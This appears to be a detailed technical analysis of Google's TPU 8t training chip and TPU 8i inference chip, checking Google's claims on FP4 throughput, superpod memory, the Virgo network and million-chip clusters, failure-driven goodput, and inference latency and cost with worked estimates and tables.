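For this reason, mixed-precision training keeps a master copy of the weights in 32 bits, as StorageReview notes. At each step, the software rounds the master copy to 4 bits, the array multiplies with the rounded weights, and the software uses the resulting gradients to adjust the master copy. If each step should raise a weight of 1 by 0.001, a weight stored only in 4 bits would round back to 1 every time, because the next value up is 1.5. The changes add up in the master copy, so after 300 steps the weight reaches 1.3, which rounds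 to 1.5 in 4 bits.

FP4 therefore saves more time than memory. Adam, a widely used method for adjusting weights, keeps two 32-bit running averages for each weight, which together with the master copy take up 12 bytes. The copy used for multiplying adds half a byte in FP4 or two bytes in BF16. A trillion-parameter model then takes up 12.5 TB with FP4 instead of 14 TB with BF16, before counting gradients and intermediate results. At 12.5 TB, it would fill the HBM of 58 chips. The saving is greater inside the chip, where the same SRAM holds four times as many weights in FP4 as in BF16.

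Gupta and Mugazambi write that large models keep their accuracy in FP4, but they show no training results. Google's speaker at Hot Chips was more careful, saying that not all functions can use FP4, so the chip also has to mix formats efficiently. According to XPU.pub, FP4 is less common in training than in inference. How much of a training run can use FP4 matters because Google's main performance claim for the superpod depends on that format.

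### From tray to superpod

A tray holds four TPU 8t chips, and a superpod has 300 racks. That works out to 2,400 trays per superpod and eight trays, or 32 chips, per rack. If Google still builds its torus from cubes of 64 chips, each cube takes up two racks and a superpod contains 150 cubes, compared with 144 in an Ironwood pod.

The totals that Google announced are correct:

9,600 × 12.6 PFLOPS = 120,960 PFLOPS, or about 121 EFLOPS

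9,600 × 216 GB = 2,073,600 GB, or about 2.07 PB

A program can spread a model over all two petabytes of the superpod's memory, which Vahdat calls shared memory and "a single, massive pool", but a chip can't read all of it equally fast. Each chip's direct links carry 19.2 terabits a second, or 2.4 TB/s, counting both directions. Split among six neighbors, that is 0.2 TB/s each way per link. A chip reads its own HBM about 33 times as fast as it can receive data from one neighbor, and data from farther away has to pass through other chips. The superpod has more chips than an Ironwood pod but about 8% less total memory bandwidth.

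### Is a superpod nearly three times as fast?

Google says a TPU 8t superpod delivers "nearly 3x" the computing power of the previous generation. The superpod's 121 EFLOPS is 2.85 times Ironwood's 42.5, but the first figure is for FP4 and the second is for FP8, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* confirms.

A like-for-like comparison requires TPU 8t's FP8 speed, which Google left out of its launch material, as XPU.pub complained in April. JAX's reference page lists BF16 and FP8 speeds for Ironwood but has no row for TPU 8t. In July, JAX's list of chip versions included TPU 8i but not TPU 8t.

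The earlier estimate of 6.3 PFLOPS in FP8 rests on Gupta and Mugazambi's statement that native FP4 doubles the throughput of the matrix unit. StorageReview takes this to mean twice the speed of 8-bit arithmetic, which is the natural reading. TPU 8t would then be 1.37 times as fast as Ironwood in FP8. If BF16 runs at half the FP8 speed, as it does on Ironwood, it would reach about 3.15 PFLOPS, also 1.37 times Ironwood's speed. The BF16 estimate is less certain, because halving the number of bits doesn't always double the speed. JAX lists the same speed for BF16 and FP8 on Trillium, the sixth-generation TPU.

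On this reading, the factor of 2.85 breaks down as follows:

2 (FP4 instead of FP8) × 1.37 (more arithmetic per chip) × 1.04 (more chips per pod) = 2.85

Google's version is defensible for a program that uses FP4 on both machines. Ironwood runs FP4 no faster than FP8, so peak speed for that program is 2.85 times as high on TPU 8t. But a team that trains in FP8 on Ironwood and continues to do so on TPU 8t would gain only about 42%. Most teams would probably fall somewhere in between. The table shows the gain if part of the arithmetic runs in FP4 on TPU 8t and the rest in FP8, while Ironwood runs everything at its FP8 speed.

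| Share of arithmetic in FP4 | Effective peak of TPU 8t | Gain per chip | Gain per pod |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 PFLOPS | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Half | 8.4 PFLOPS | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Three quarters | 10.1 PFLOPS | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| All | 12.6 PFLOPS | 2.7 | 2.8 |

The last quarter of the arithmetic matters most, because whatever stays in FP8 takes twice as long. These are also peak speeds, and a real training run gains less if it waits for data from memory or other chips.

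### Rings and slices

TPU 8t keeps the 3D torus, which suits training because most messages only go to a neighbor. The advantage shows in how the time for a collective grows with the length of the ring. In an all-reduce around a ring of n chips, each chip sends out its data almost twice, whatever the value of n:

time for an all-reduce ≈ 2 × (n − 1)/n × data per chip ÷ 0.4 TB/s

The 0.4 TB/s is what a chip can send through its two links in one direction of the torus. With 1 GB of gradients per chip, a ring of 4 chips takes 3.75 milliseconds and a ring of 16 takes 4.7. In an all-to-all, the average message travels a quarter of the way around the ring and occupies every link it crosses, so the time is proportional to the ring's length:

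time for an all-to-all ≈ n/8 × data per chip ÷ 0.2 TB/s

For 1 GB per chip, 4 chips take 2.5 milliseconds and 16 chips take 10 milliseconds. Both formulas ignore the fixed delay at each hop, which matters less in training than in inference because training messages are large.

StorageReview justifies the torus by saying that ring-shaped collectives dominate the training of leading models. It also says that most of those models now use mixture of experts, which needs an all-to-all exchange. These statements are in tension, because the torus fits dense models perfectly but is a compromise for mixture-of-experts models. Developers can limit the slowdown by placing the experts along a short ring and by exchanging one group of tokens while the arrays work on another.

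TPU 8t's links are twice as fast as Ironwood's. The chip has about 46% more link bandwidth per unit of arithmetic than Ironwood in FP8, but 27% less in FP4. Without the doubling, the faster multipliers would have been idle much of the time for lack of data.

Few jobs need all 9,600 chips, so Google uses the optical circuit switches to divide a superpod into slices of linked chips. Each slice runs one job and forms a complete torus. The operator can also choose the slice's shape. For a 1,024-chip job, a slice of 8 by 8 by 16 has two short rings and a long one, while a slice of 4 by 16 by 16 has one very short ring, which could suit the experts, and two long ones.

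ServeTheHome reports that slices can have any size or shape. But *How to Think About TPUs* explains that on earlier TPUs, the optical links are on the outside of the cubes, so a slice smaller than a cube, such as 2 by 2 by 4 chips, can't close its rings. Most communication then takes about twice as long. Unless Google has changed the cubes, the same is true of TPU 8t, though customers renting a training chip of this class will usually want more than the 64 chips in a cube.

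### Getting data into the chip

Every tray of TPUs needs a host, an ordinary computer that feeds the chips with data and starts their programs. On earlier generations, all data from outside the pod went through the host's memory:

1. A storage server sends the data over the data center network to the host's network card.
2. The card writes the data into the host's memory.
3. The host copies the data over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its devices, into the TPU's HBM.

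The data are written to the host's memory and then read back out, and the host's processor has to manage the transfer. On TPU 8t, the network card writes straight into the HBM over PCIe, which removes the second step. Google calls this TPUDirect RDMA (remote direct memory access) when the data come from TPUs in another pod, and TPUDirect Storage when they come from a file system. Google is catching up with Nvidia, which has offered the equivalent for its GPUs for years.

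Google claims ten times faster storage access than on Ironwood, but most of the gain comes from the file system rather than the chip. Gupta and Mugazambi credit TPUDirect Storage with doubling the bandwidth for large transfers, and they reach the tenfold figure by combining it with a faster version of Managed Lustre, Google Cloud's file system for such work. Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026) say in *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* that Managed Lustre itself now delivers 10 TB/s, ten times as much as the year before.

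Training on text needs far less bandwidth than that. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so a superpod working at half its FP4 peak on a model with 100 billion parameters would process about 100 million tokens a second. At around 4 bytes per token, that is 0.4 GB/s, and Managed Lustre could supply 25,000 times as much. Images and video take up far more space, but they usually arrive compressed, and if the host has to decode them first, they can't bypass the host.

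The fast path matters most for checkpoints, the copies of a model's state that operators save to restart after a failure. StorageReview says the largest checkpoints reach hundreds of terabytes. Writing 200 TB takes 20 seconds at 10 TB/s and more than three minutes at a tenth of that speed. If the chips stop during each save and operators save every half hour, the slower system would lose about 10% of its time and the faster one about 1%.

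### Hosts and cooling

Eighth-generation hosts run on Axion, Google's own Arm-based processor, instead of the x86 processors Google used before. Because TPUDirect takes over the bulk transfers, the host handles only the work that needs a general-purpose processor. It decodes and shuffles training data, starts each step on its chips and coordinates checkpoint saves.

A slow host can delay the entire pod, since chips that work in lockstep wait for the last one. If a superpod had one host per tray, or 2,400 in all, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a delay during a training step, about one step in five would be delayed. StorageReview reports that Google addresses this by giving the chips more hosts and isolating each host's memory from the others'. However, Vahdat lists both measures under TPU 8i in the launch post, without saying whether Google also used them for TPU 8t, though it may well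 have.

Google says that designing the host with the chip lets it make the whole system more efficient, which is plausible, but the TPU doesn't depend on Axion. XPU.pub suspects that the two still communicate over PCIe, which any server processor supports. In November, Google announced TPU 8tx, which pairs the same silicon as TPU 8t with an AMD processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*.

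Google has not published TPU 8t's power consumption. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* puts Ironwood at roughly 600 watts. If TPU 8t offers 2.7 times the peak speed at twice the performance per watt, it would draw around 820 watts, and the 32 chips in a rack would draw 26 kilowatts, excluding hosts and networking. Actual power consumption could be lower, because Google's efficiency claim may refer to a mix of number formats in which speed rises by less than 2.7 times.

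Google cools the chips with its fourth-generation liquid cooling system, which Vahdat says supports densities that air cooling can't. On TPU 8t, the liquid also cools the optical components for the first time. Google said at Hot Chips that temperature matters for reliability, because wear in a chip roughly doubles with every increase of 10 to 15 °C. One failed part can interrupt a job running on all 9,600 chips, so a few degrees noticeably affect how often training stops.

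## The claim of a million TPUs in one training cluster

Training jobs too large for one superpod must run across slower networks. Google gave two figures for how large such jobs can get, and press reports have often conflated them.

| | Chips | Superpods | What joins them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superpod | 9,600 | 1 | Direct links (ICI) |
| Virgo network | about 134,000 | about 14 | Two layers of switches |
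| Logical cluster | more than 1 million | about 104 | Pathways and JAX software, running over networks between sites |

A logical cluster is a set of machines that software treats as one, however they are wired. A million chips would fill about seven and a half Virgo networks of 134,000 chips each. Vahdat and Lohmeyer describe the 134,000 chips as being in a single data center and the million as spread "across multiple data center sites". The Decoder (2026) confused the two claims when it wrote that Virgo itself can connect data centers into clusters of up to a million TPUs.

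Gupta and Mugazambi also write that a Virgo network "delivers over 1.7K ExaFlops", but this is the combined FP4 peak of 14 superpods (14 × 121 = 1,694 EFLOPS), not a measured speed. Vahdat and Lohmeyer write that Google also offers Nvidia's Rubin GPUs on the same kind of network, with up to 80,000 in one data center and 960,000 across sites. Anthropic's commitment to more than a million TPUs refers to the number it is purchasing, not the size of one cluster.

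Google spreads such a cluster over several sites mainly because of electricity. *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks* (Koley and Singh, 2026) explains that moving power to a data center is far harder than moving data over fiber. At the 820 watts per chip estimated earlier, a million TPU 8t chips would draw 820 megawatts, before counting hosts, networks and cooling. The chips in a full Virgo network would draw about 110 megawatts.

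### How Virgo works

In earlier generations, traffic between pods went over Jupiter, Google's general data center network. Training strains a shared network because thousands of chips finish a step together and send data at once. *Introducing Virgo Network, Google’s scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) describes bursts that last milliseconds and fill the links completely.

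Google therefore built Virgo for traffic between accelerators only. Jupiter still connects the racks to storage and general-purpose computers, and carries traffic between sites in very large training runs. Google can now upgrade either network without disturbing the other.

Virgo has two layers of switches. Chips connect to the first layer, and every first-layer switch connects to every switch in the second. A message between distant chips passes through three switches: one in the first layer, one in the second and another in the first. A third layer would add two more switches to the longest routes, increasing delay.

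Two layers are enough only if the switches have many ports. In the standard design, a first-layer switch uses half its ports for chips and half for the second layer, so switches with k ports can connect k²/2 chips. That is 2,048 chips with 64 ports and 131,072 with 512. Google has not published the number of ports in Virgo's switches, but if each chip has its own connection, 134,000 chips would take about 520 ports per switch.

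Splitting the network into planes makes this easier. Each plane is a complete network with its own switches and control software, and a chip sends part of its data through every plane. If a chip has 400 gigabits a second of bandwidth and there are four planes, each plane needs ports of only 100 gigabits a second. A switch that could serve 256 ports at the full rate can then serve 1,024. If one plane fails, the chips lose a quarter of their bandwidth but stay connected. Google has not said how many planes Virgo has.

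The network can carry up to 47 petabits a second between one half of the chips and the other, a measure called bisection bandwidth. Google calls Virgo non-blocking, which means that all the chips in one half can send to the other half at full speed at the same time. If the 47 petabits include both directions, each chip gets about 350 gigabits a second each way. That is about 3.5 times the 100 gigabits of the previous generation, Ironwood, which roughly fits Google's claim of up to four times the bandwidth.

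Within the superpod, however, a chip can send 9,600 gigabits a second over its direct links, about 27 times as much. Virgo is fast for a data center network, but a program that treated 14 superpods as one would run very slowly.

Siman-Tov and Singh also report that network delay is 40% lower than in the previous generation. That figure is for an unloaded network, but training loads the network heavily at the end of every step.

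### What Pathways does

Pathways is Google's software for running one program on many groups of chips. In ordinary JAX, every host runs its own copy of the program, and the copies have to stay synchronized. With Pathways, a single process can direct the whole job. Pathways assigns the chips, arranges them into the grid the program expects, and moves data between the groups.

It can't make the slow links any faster, so engineers divide the work to send as little as possible over them:

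1. Within a superpod, the chips split up the model's layers and matrices, which requires constant exchanges over the direct links.
2. Each superpod, or group of superpods if the model is very large, holds a complete copy of the model and trains on its own part of the batch. The copies add up their gradients over Virgo once per step.
3. Copies at different sites also combine their results, either at every step or less often.

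Google has trained models across multiple sites for years. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics reported in 2023 that Google had used several data centers to train Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, though Google would not say how many. Google can therefore almost certainly run one job in several places, but it is unclear how much speed remains when the job grows to a million chips.

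### What near-linear scaling means

Scaling is near-linear if twice as many chips do almost twice as much work in the same time. Google claims near-linear scaling for a Virgo network and, in Koley and Singh's post, for up to a million TPU 8t chips. It has published no percentage for either. It also hasn't published the model or batch size behind the claim, and both greatly affect scaling.

The table assumes a model with a trillion parameters, a batch of 100 million tokens, and one copy of the model per superpod. At half its FP4 peak, a superpod processes about 10 million tokens a second, so one step on a single superpod takes 9.9 seconds. With more superpods, each processes a smaller share of the batch, but they have to add up their gradients. In BF16 the gradients are 2 TB, or 208 MB for each of a superpod's 9,600 chips, and each chip sends almost twice that in an all-reduce. The table also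 assumes Virgo's 350 gigabits a second per chip within a site and, hypothetically, a tenth of that between sites.

| | 1 superpod | 14 superpods, one site | 104 superpods, several sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 9,600 | 134,400 | 998,400 |
| Arithmetic per step | 9.9 s | 0.71 s | 0.095 s |
| Exchange of gradients | none | 0.009 s | 0.094 s |
| Speed relative to one superpod | 1 | 13.8 | 52 |
| Share of linear scaling | 100% | 99% | 50% |

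For this model, scaling within one Virgo network is easily "near-linear". At a million chips, however, communication takes up half of each step, so 104 superpods do the work of 52. Each added superpod reduces the time spent on arithmetic but not the time spent exchanging data.

Chips can do part of the exchange during the backward pass, by sending the gradients of the last layers while they compute those of earlier layers. The backward pass takes about two-thirds of the arithmetic time, or 0.064 seconds here, so at least 0.03 seconds of the exchange would remain after it ends.

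A bigger batch helps more. With a billion tokens per step, the same million chips would reach 91% of linear scaling, because they would do ten times as much arithmetic between exchanges. But beyond a certain batch size, each additional token improves the update less. A cluster's tokens per second can therefore grow almost linearly with the number of chips while the model's learning speeds up much less.

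Mixture-of-experts models scale less well. If the trillion-parameter model uses only a tenth of its parameters for each token, the chips do a tenth of the arithmetic but still exchange gradients for all the parameters. At the original batch size, 14 superpods would reach about 89% of linear scaling, and 104 superpods only 9%.

### Exchanging data less often

Google's researchers have developed a family of methods, called DiLoCo, in which the copies of a model exchange data only once every many steps. The original version works as follows:

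1. Several groups of chips, called learners, start with the same weights.
2. Each learner trains on its own data for a number of steps, say 24, without contacting the others.
3. Each learner subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with.
4. The learners average these differences and treat the average as if it were a gradient. A second optimizer, which also takes the direction of earlier updates into account, uses it to adjust the shared weights.
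5. All learners continue from the new shared weights.

This cuts the total traffic by a factor of 24, but the learners still send everything in one burst. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them at different times. With 24 fragments, each step sends 83 GB of the trillion-parameter model's 2 TB of BF16 weights, and training continues during the transfer. If the sites in the example exchanged data this rarely but the superpods within each site still did so at every step, the million chips would reach about 88% of linear scaling instead of 50%, even with no overlap between communication and arithmetic.

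But in both versions, a slow or broken learner holds up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, removes this constraint. A central program on ordinary processors keeps the shared weights. It collects fragments from whichever learners are ready, merges them and sends the result back. No learner stops to wait. Learners that have processed more tokens since their last update count for more in the merge.

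Merging without waiting for slower learners can harm the model. The team trained a model with 2 billion parameters on two TPU generations at once, where the slowest learners were 18% behind the fastest even before the team added further variation. When the central program waited for all eight learners, goodput was 84%. When it merged as soon as one learner was ready, goodput reached 100%, but the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. The team then added a short grace period, during which the learners keep computing, so that more of them could join each merge. Goodput stayed at 100% and the image score recovered to 37.0. This result matters for Google's claim because a cluster of a million chips might well contain several TPU generations.

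The largest model in the team's scaling tests had 9 billion parameters. The method matched ordinary training at that size, but frontier models are many times larger. In its posts about the million-chip cluster, Google doesn't say whether the copies of a model would exchange data at every step or use a method like DiLoCo.

### How often a million chips fail

If chips fail independently, the average time between failures in a cluster is the average life of a chip divided by the number of chips. If each chip fails once in five years (about 43,800 hours) on average, a superpod has a failure every 4.6 hours. The last column of the table shows how much time a cluster can lose to each failure without losing more than 3% of its time overall.

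| Chips | One failure every | Permitted loss per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 9,600 | 4.6 hours | 8.2 minutes |
| 134,000 | 20 minutes | 35 seconds |
| 1 million | 2.6 minutes | 4.7 seconds |

The five-year figure is only an illustration, and it leaves out failures of hosts, cables, switches and software. The 3% comes from Google's goal of 97% goodput for TPU 8t, which Vahdat gave at the launch. Goodput is the share of running time that a cluster spends on useful training work. It doesn't measure how fast the chips work during that time. A job with 97% goodput that runs at 60% of peak speed while working averages about 58% of peak overall.

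A single superpod seems able to meet the goal with ordinary checkpoints. Suppose the trillion-parameter job saves its 12.5 TB state every ten minutes, which takes 1.25 seconds at 10 TB/s, and needs two minutes to restart after a failure. Each failure also loses the work done since the last checkpoint, which averages five minutes. With a failure every 4.6 hours, those seven minutes and the time spent saving take up 2.8% of the running time, for a goodput of 97.2%.

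With 134,000 chips, the same routine gives about 64%. With a million, the cluster has only about a 2% chance of running for ten minutes without a failure, so it would hardly ever reach the next checkpoint. A million-chip job therefore can't stop as a whole each time a chip fails.

### How Google pursues the 97% target

The first task is to detect the fault. A chip that stops responding can leave all the others waiting, while one that only slows down, called a straggler, is harder to find because the job keeps running. Google's software looks for both, and its automatic detection of stopped chips is new. Koley and Singh say the network also takes measurements less than a millisecond apart, which reveal traffic bursts that conventional 30-second monitoring usually misses.

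Some faults don't require restarting the job. A torus offers several routes between any two chips, and Google says TPU 8t can send data around a broken link between chips while the job continues. If one of Virgo's planes fails, the others remain available.

When a chip breaks, the optical circuit switches bring in a replacement. The job then resumes from a checkpoint, as ServeTheHome reports from Hot Chips. Spares cost money, since they do no work for the job while they wait. If Google kept one spare 64-chip cube for every 50 cubes in use, about 2% of its chips would be spares, and a goodput figure for the job alone would not include them.

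A job recovers faster if it doesn't have to reload a checkpoint from storage. When several groups of chips hold copies of the model, a replacement group can copy the current state from an intact one. Google used this method for its first Gemini models and in 2023 reported 97% goodput for the largest job, up from 85% for earlier models. Google's target for TPU 8t is therefore to maintain a level it had already reached, but with larger pods and more of them.

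TPU 8t can also test itself during idle cycles, a feature ServeTheHome describes as new in this generation. Such tests are valuable because a damaged chip may return wrong numbers without stopping the job, and the error can spread through the gradients to every copy of the model.

These measures shorten each interruption, while Decoupled DiLoCo limits how many chips an interruption affects. Its developers calculated the goodput of simulated clusters in which each chip fails once a year, five times as often as in the example above.

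| Training method | 150,000 chips | 300,000 chips | 1.2 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group that stops after each failure | 72% | 57% | 27% |
| One group that continues with fewer chips | 88% | 80% | 58% |
| 8 independent learners | 98% | 96% | 88% |
| 16 independent learners | 99% | 98% | 93% |

A million chips that each fail every five years have as many failures as 200,000 chips that each fail every year, so their results should lie roughly between the first two columns, where 8 learners come close to 97% and 16 exceed it. In this simulation, one tightly synchronized group stays well below 97% even if it can continue with fewer chips. If Google wants 97% at a million chips, it will probably need something like independent learners, or chips that fail much less often than once in five years.

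The losses in model quality were small. With simulated failures on 1.2 million chips, a 5-billion-parameter model trained by 8 learners averaged 69.8 on text tasks and 58.6 on image tasks. Conventional training that continued with fewer chips scored 69.7 and 59.4, but at 58% goodput it would have taken much longer.

### Has anyone trained on a million TPUs?

Google's April and May posts describe what the system can do, but Google has not announced a training run on a million TPUs or on a full Virgo network. The research on Decoupled DiLoCo comes closest, but it only simulated the million chips. The team used thousands of real chips and reduced the real batch in proportion whenever a simulated chip failed, to mimic the effect of failures in a larger cluster.

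Gemini 4 is the obvious candidate for a very large training run. In July, Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) described it as "our most ambitious pre-training run yet". According to The Decoder, chief executive Sundar Pichai said the next generation of frontier models needs "much larger base models". Neither statement gives the number of chips or the TPU generation.

Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list of documents describing the company's models, has an entry for Gemini 4 Argon dated October 13, 2026. Earlier cards have revealed little about hardware. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* says that Google trained the model on TPUs and that large pods help with growing models, but it doesn't identify the pods used. The July 2026 card for Gemini Robotics ER 2 (Google DeepMind, 2026) lists TPUs as the hardware and JAX and Pathways as the software. This confirms Google uses the software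 behind the million-chip claim for its own models, but doesn't show at what scale.

Google's *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU* says that the company trains its models on the newest TPU generations, so it could have trained Gemini 4 on TPU 8t before customers had access to the chip. But training began by July, only three months after Google announced TPU 8t, and Ironwood pods were already in service, so much or all of the training may have run on Ironwood.

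## TPU 8i: an inference chip built around memory and synchronization

TPU 8i performs up to 10.1 PFLOPS in FP4. It has 384 MB of SRAM and 288 GB of HBM with a bandwidth of 8,601 GB/s. Google gave it less computing power and more memory than TPU 8t because memory reads and waiting for other chips limit decoding speed.

After the November announcements, Google Cloud still listed TPU 8i as "coming soon". SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* describes it as a future entry in the company's InferenceX benchmark. For now, outsiders have to rely on Google's specifications and measurements on Ironwood.

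### Inside the package

According to heise online, the package holds two compute dies, eight stacks of HBM3e and an I/O die. Two more pieces of silicon at the upper corners may be there only to stabilize the assembly. Each compute die has one TensorCore and, as StorageReview reports, its own four HBM stacks.

| | Whole chip | Each compute die |
|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic, FP4 | 10.1 PFLOPS | about 5 PFLOPS |
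| SRAM | 384 MB | 192 MB |
| HBM stacks | 8 | 4 |
| HBM capacity | 288 GB | 144 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 8.6 TB/s | 4.3 TB/s |

StorageReview argues that two smaller cores suit decoding better than one large core, which would stall whenever it had to wait for other chips. That is plausible, but Ironwood also has two TensorCores, so TPU 8t is the chip that departed from the earlier design. A second die also makes it easier to attach memory because, as Ma and Patterson note, memory connects along a die's edge, and two dies have more edge than one.

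The arrangement makes programming harder. On Ironwood, software treats the two dies as separate devices joined by a fast link, according to SemiAnalysis. If TPU 8i works the same way, programmers have to split each model between its two dies.

TPU 8i does not use the fastest HBM available. Each stack delivers about 1,075 GB/s, while Ma and Patterson list 1,254 GB/s for the fastest HBM3e and 2,048 GB/s for HBM4, which arrived in 2026. Eight HBM4 stacks would almost double the chip's bandwidth. Cost may have been one reason to stay with HBM3e, since HBM has become more expensive per gigabyte.

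At full speed, the chip takes 33 milliseconds to read all its HBM. A service that gives each user 100 tokens a second has 10 milliseconds per token, enough time to read only 86 of the 288 GB. The rest can still hold, for example, the KV caches of agents waiting for a search result. More memory per chip also lets a model fit on fewer chips, which shortens communication between them.

The chip's 10.1 PFLOPS are far more than ordinary decoding needs, but speculative decoding can use some of the surplus. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. If the small model guesses four tokens and the first three are right, the user gets those three plus the large model's choice for the fourth, and the chip has read the large model's weights only once. In September 2026, SemiAnalysis listed speculative decoding first among the improvements still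 needed in the software for outside TPU customers.

### The cost of low latency

Serving more users at once makes each token cheaper, but each user gets tokens more slowly. SemiAnalysis measured this on Ironwood with Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters. At 100 tokens a second per user, a million tokens cost $0.181, counting both prompts and answers. At 20 tokens a second, its figures imply a cost of about $0.036, a fifth as much, but users waited an average of 5.4 seconds for the first token.

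The following formulas show why:

time per token = (weights + users × cache per user) ÷ memory bandwidth + waiting for other chips

chip time per token = number of chips × time per token ÷ users

Take an illustrative model with 60 layers and 400 billion parameters of one byte each, running on 64 TPU 8i chips. In every layer, it stores a key and a value for each of 8 key-value heads, and each of these is a list of 128 one-byte numbers. One token of context then takes up

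2 × 60 × 8 × 128 = 122,880 bytes, or about 123 KB

A user with 8,000 tokens of context needs about 1 GB of cache. If each layer needs three collectives and each takes 10 microseconds, they add 1.8 milliseconds of waiting per token.

| Users at once | Time per token | Tokens per second for each user | Chip-seconds per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 ms | 370 | 1,730 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 ms | 230 | 280 |
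| 4,000 | 9.7 ms | 100 | 155 |
| 10,000 | 20.4 ms | 49 | 130 |

Cutting the number of users from 10,000 to 100 makes the service 7.5 times as fast for each user but 13 times as expensive per token. Reading the weights and waiting for other chips take 2.5 milliseconds regardless of the number of users. That is almost all of the time each user waits for a token when there are 100 users, but little of it when there are 10,000. A chip designed for fast answers therefore has to reduce that fixed time.

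### One token in a mixture-of-experts model

Engineers can divide a mixture-of-experts model among chips in several ways. In one arrangement that SemiAnalysis describes for Ironwood, each user's cache stays on one device, while the experts are spread over all of them. A new token then goes through these steps:

1. The user's device reads the attention weights from HBM and computes the token's key and value, which go into the cache, and a third list of numbers, the query.
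2. It compares the query with every key in the user's cache and uses the resulting scores to form a weighted average of the values.
3. A small set of weights called the router scores the experts, and the software picks the best few, such as 8 out of 256.
4. The devices send each other their tokens and the lists of chosen experts.
5. Each device reads its own experts' weights from HBM and runs the matching tokens through them.
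6. The devices add up the experts' results, weighted by the router's scores, and the sum returns to the user's device. If one expert produces (4, 2) with a weight of 0.75 and another produces (8, −2) with a weight of 0.25, the sum is (5, 1).
7. After the last layer, if several devices each hold part of the vocabulary, they have to compare their best candidates before the software can choose the next token.

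The exchanges in steps 4 and 6 happen in every mixture-of-experts layer, and the next layer can't start until they finish. At 100 tokens a second, a model with 60 layers has 167 microseconds for each layer. Google's engineers found that merging two of the exchanges in step 4 could save about 80 microseconds per layer on DeepSeek-V3, or about 4.6 milliseconds per token over the model's 58 mixture-of-experts layers.

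The merged exchanges carried only small lists and most of the time was delay, so links with more bandwidth would have helped little. The result also suggests that calculations such as those of Davies and colleagues, who assumed 1.5 microseconds per collective, can greatly underestimate how long collectives take in real software.

### The Collectives Acceleration Engine

TPU 8i has a dedicated circuit for combining results, the Collectives Acceleration Engine (CAE). According to ServeTheHome's report from Hot Chips, it sits on the I/O die, next to the network hardware. Without such a circuit, adding a number from another chip can take a long route:

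1. The data arrive at the I/O die and move to a compute die.
2. The chip writes them to HBM.
3. The core reads them back and adds its own numbers.
4. The result returns to the I/O die and leaves for the next chip.

The CAE adds the numbers on the I/O die, which avoids the trip to the compute die and the HBM accesses. Ma and Patterson put a single HBM read at only 10 to 100 nanoseconds, but a sum that passes through several chips can incur that delay at each one. Nvidia does some of this addition in its network switches as data passes through them. Google's optical circuit switches only redirect light, so the TPUs have to do the addition.

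Google says the CAE makes collectives up to five times faster, but Gupta and Mugazambi claim a fivefold cut only in on-chip latency, which excludes the time data spend traveling between chips. If 4 of the 10 microseconds in the example above are on-chip, the CAE would reduce them to 0.8, and the whole collective would take 6.8 microseconds. Over 180 collectives, this would save almost 0.6 milliseconds per token. With 100 users, each token would take 21% less time and cost 21% less. With 10,000 users, the saving would be only 3%. Google has not published the split between on-chip and network delay, but a larger saving with fewer users is consistent with its statement that TPU 8i gains most over Ironwood at low latency.

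The CAE replaces Ironwood's SparseCores, which were useful in inference. SemiAnalysis reports that moving one type of collective to the SparseCores, together with better use of the link between the dies, raised Ironwood's throughput by 4% to 14% on long prompts. But moving small collectives could make them slower, because handing work to a SparseCore takes time, so Google's software keeps them on the TensorCore if they fit in SRAM.

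SparseCores also sort tokens by expert, and Google has not explained which part of TPU 8i does this instead. For small batches, Ironwood's software can already rearrange the tokens by matrix multiplication. For example, multiplying two tokens by a matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) swaps them. This takes more arithmetic than sorting, but it uses multipliers that would otherwise be idle. On Ironwood, it raised throughput by 7% with 64 simultaneous requests. Gupta and Mugazambi say the compiler handles the CAE automatically, but programmers who wrote their own SparseCore code for Ironwood will presumably have to replace that code.

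### Does the working set fit on the chip?

In the launch post, Vahdat wrote that TPU 8i's memory keeps "a model's active working set entirely on-chip". Google Cloud similarly describes the chip as "hosting massive KV Caches entirely on silicon". For the illustrative model, which needs 123 KB of cache per token, 384 MB of SRAM holds the cache for only about 3,100 tokens, or a few pages of text.

| Memory | Tokens it can hold | Users with 8,000 tokens each | Users with 128,000 tokens each |
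|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM of one chip | 3,100 | less than 1 | less than 1 |
| SRAM of 1,024 chips | 3.2 million | 400 | 25 |
| HBM of one chip | 2.3 million | 293 | 18 |
| HBM of 1,024 chips | 2.4 billion | 300,000 | 18,750 |

A pod's SRAM can therefore hold the caches of a few hundred ordinary conversations, but a single chip's HBM can hold almost three-quarters as many tokens as all of that SRAM. Both SRAM figures are upper limits because they assume that the SRAM holds nothing else and that the cache divides evenly among the chips. With this model, dividing the cache by key-value head works on at most eight chips. Qwen3.5 has only two key-value heads, so splitting its attention eight ways leaves four copies of each.

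The table's most important omission is the weights. The illustrative model's weights take up 400 GB, slightly more than the 393 GB of SRAM on 1,024 chips. In FP4 they would fit, but they would take up about half the SRAM. Groq and Cerebras, another chip company, both tried to avoid external memory by filling very large chips with SRAM. Ma and Patterson write that language models soon outgrew the SRAM and that both companies had to add DRAM.

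Even filling the SRAM with cached data saves less time than Google's description suggests. TPU 8i can read 384 MB from HBM in 45 microseconds. StorageReview estimates that SRAM is roughly ten times as fast, so reading the same data from SRAM takes about 4.5 microseconds. In ordinary decoding, the chip needs each part of a user's cache only once per token, so keeping 384 MB of it in SRAM saves about 40 microseconds per token. In the example with 100 users, that is 1.5% of the time per token.

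The saving is larger when many users share a prompt, such as the same long instructions for an agent. The chip can then load the shared part of the cache into SRAM once and use it for all of them, instead of reading it from HBM for each user.

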